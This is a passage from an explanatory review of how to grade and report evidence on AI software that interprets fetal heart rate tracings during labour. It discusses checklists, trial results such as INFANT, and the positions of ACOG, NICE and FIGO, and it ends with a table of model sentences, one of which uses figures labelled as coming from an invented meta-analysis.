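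The same studies can receive a different rating if the review question changes. If the reviewers asked only whether models recognise acidaemia at the end of labour, indirectness would no longer be a serious problem, and the rating for specificity would rise to low. If they asked whether models identify babies who will develop HIE, they might lower the rating by two levels for indirectness, because many babies with a low pH are unharmed. Even a high rating would apply only to accuracy. Reviewers would need trials to rate the evidence on whether babies do better.

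D'Alberti and colleagues reviewed AI for detecting heart defects on fetal ultrasound. They found a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 91%, but rated the evidence as low certainty using GRADE. To assess indirectness, they considered whether the studies' patients and images resembled those in ordinary clinics, and whether the AI had worked in real time or on stored images. Sensitivity rose to 92% and specificity to 94% when they left out three studies at high risk of bias, so those studies had not inflated the pooled figures, although the remaining studies could still share other faults.

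### What reviewers and developers should report

A reader can check ratings like these only if the review and its studies report enough detail. PRISMA-DTA (2018) is a 27-item checklist for reviews of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers who follow it state the test's intended role in care and, where relevant, the minimum accuracy it would need. They explain how they handled different thresholds, reference standards and unreadable results, and they give the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each study. Their conclusions should discuss the test's intended role. Unlike the general PRISMA checklist it was adapted from, PRISMA-DTA has no item on publication bias. A review of CTG models could therefore follow it fully without discussing missing studies.

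Reviewers often cannot meet the requirement for counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Only one of the studies in D'Alberti's review published them, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the counts for the others from the reported sensitivity, specificity and share of affected babies.

Two other checklists apply to the individual studies. STARD-AI (2025) has 40 items and is for studies that test how accurately an AI system detects a condition. Researchers who follow it report where the data came from, how they divided the data, whether they set the threshold in advance, and whether the system's performance differs between groups of patients. They also report any treatment given between the test and the reference standard, which in labour would include a caesarean prompted by a worrying tracing.

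TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for models that estimate the probability of an outcome. It has 27 items, or 52 counting sub-items, including sample size, missing data, calibration and access to the code. D'Alberti and colleagues left out the sub-item on treatments because surgery for a heart defect comes after birth. Reviewers of CTG models should keep it, since treatment during labour can change the outcome the model predicts.

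Many AI studies fall well short of these standards. The 15 ultrasound studies reported a median of 53% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and six reported less than half. All were submitted before the checklist appeared, so the low scores do not mean researchers ignored it. A study with a serious fault could still score highly if researchers reported the fault clearly.

### How published conclusions compare with their evidence

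Balayla and Shrem conclude that the use of "AI and computer analysis" during labour "does not improve neonatal outcomes". The three trials they reviewed tested older software. The results give good reason to doubt that such programs bring a large benefit, but they provide no evidence about deep networks trained on the outcomes of past births.

The wording is also too definite for rare outcomes such as HIE, on which the trials were inconclusive. "Did not significantly improve outcomes in three trials of older software" would fit the evidence better.

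The reports on INFANT itself were worded more carefully. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, in *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour*, wrote that "this trial does not support the hypothesis" that computerised interpretation improves outcomes. NIHR, which funded the trial, gave its summary a sweeping title, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour does not improve outcomes*, but limited the conclusion to systems that analyse only the fetal heart rate. This leaves open whether a system that also used the mother's history and the progress of labour would do better.

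Varisco and colleagues call machine learning "a promising direction" for predicting acidaemia because models that combine several features do better than single features. This is a reasonable claim about prediction, but it doesn't mean that the models are accurate enough for clinical use.

"Promising" is also hard to prove wrong. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues used the same word in 2015 for commercial programs that analyse CTG, when INFANT and FM-ALERT had finished but not yet reported. Neither trial showed a benefit. The early results justified running the trials but not buying the software. Reviewers who call a model promising should therefore name the study needed next.

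### What the professional guidelines recommend

ACOG's 2025 guideline makes a strong recommendation, based on moderate-quality evidence, against "primary reliance" on computerised approaches for interpreting the fetal heart rate and managing labour. This wording does not rule out using software as a second reader alongside staff.

Mercer and colleagues give three main reasons: INFANT, Balayla and Shrem's review, and a deep-learning study by McCoy and colleagues. McCoy's model had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78% for a pH below 7.05. Mercer and colleagues infer that 22% of patients "would need preventive deliveries" while more than a fifth of the cases would still be missed. This assumes that every alarm leads to a delivery, but their guideline recommends trying simpler measures before a caesarean for a Category II tracing.

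The guideline also repeats Balayla and Shrem's finding as a result about "AI", right after describing McCoy's deep-learning model. Readers could easily assume that the 55,000 women in the trials were monitored with similar technology.

Mercer and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that no case–control or cohort study has found an AI approach that appears to improve prediction. The neural network that O'Sullivan and colleagues describe found more of the affected babies than actual care did, with a similar false alarm rate. Such comparisons are unfair to staff, but the result still suggests better prediction. The recommendation is still sensible, because no trial has shown that babies do better when staff rely on a program.

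NICE's guideline makes no recommendation on computerised interpretation. It describes heart rate monitoring as "not a standalone diagnostic tool" and requires a second clinician to review each hourly assessment in person ("fresh eyes"). The lack of a recommendation does not mean that NICE decided against such software. According to NICE, the only evidence it reviewed for the 2022 guideline was on fetal blood sampling, and the updates up to March 2026 do not mention computerised interpretation either.

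The National Guideline Alliance's *Addendum to intrapartum care* (2016), a consultation draft prepared for NICE, has a section comparing computerised systems with human interpretation. It came out before INFANT's results, so a new review would have much more evidence.

Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues set out FIGO's position in 2015, writing that computer analysis should be "used with caution" until further research had tested whether it detects oxygen shortage and prevents harm. Ayres-de-Campos and another panel member disclosed that they had helped develop SisPorto. They received no money from its sale, but their university received royalties. A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no newer FIGO statement on the subject.

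### Sentences that the evidence could support

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by specifying the kind of software, the births studied, the comparison and the outcome. The figures in the first sentence below come from the invented meta-analysis.

| Model sentence | Evidence it needs | Available by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| "On stored recordings, models flagged 75% of babies with a pH below 7.05, but sensitivity in a new hospital could be anywhere from 31% to 95%." | Sound tests on separate groups of births, with one pH cut-off and a prediction interval | No published meta-analysis found for labour |
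| "Clinicians reading stored tracings identified more babies with acidaemia when they had the program's analysis. The effect on care is unknown." | A randomised study of readers, scored against cord pH | Yes, for DeepCTG 1.0 on 100 births from one hospital |
| "In two large trials, software that scores familiar features of the tracing did not significantly improve babies' outcomes. The trials did not test deep networks trained on birth outcomes." | Randomised trials comparing care with and without the software | Yes, from INFANT and FM-ALERT |
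| "In women who need continuous monitoring, this program prevents a stated number of HIE cases per 10,000 births, at the cost of a stated number of extra caesareans." | Randomised trials of that program, large enough to measure both effects | No |

HIE is so rare that most programs may never have the evidence to support the last sentence. Trials could measure severe acidaemia instead, but the conclusion should then be about acidaemia, not brain injury.
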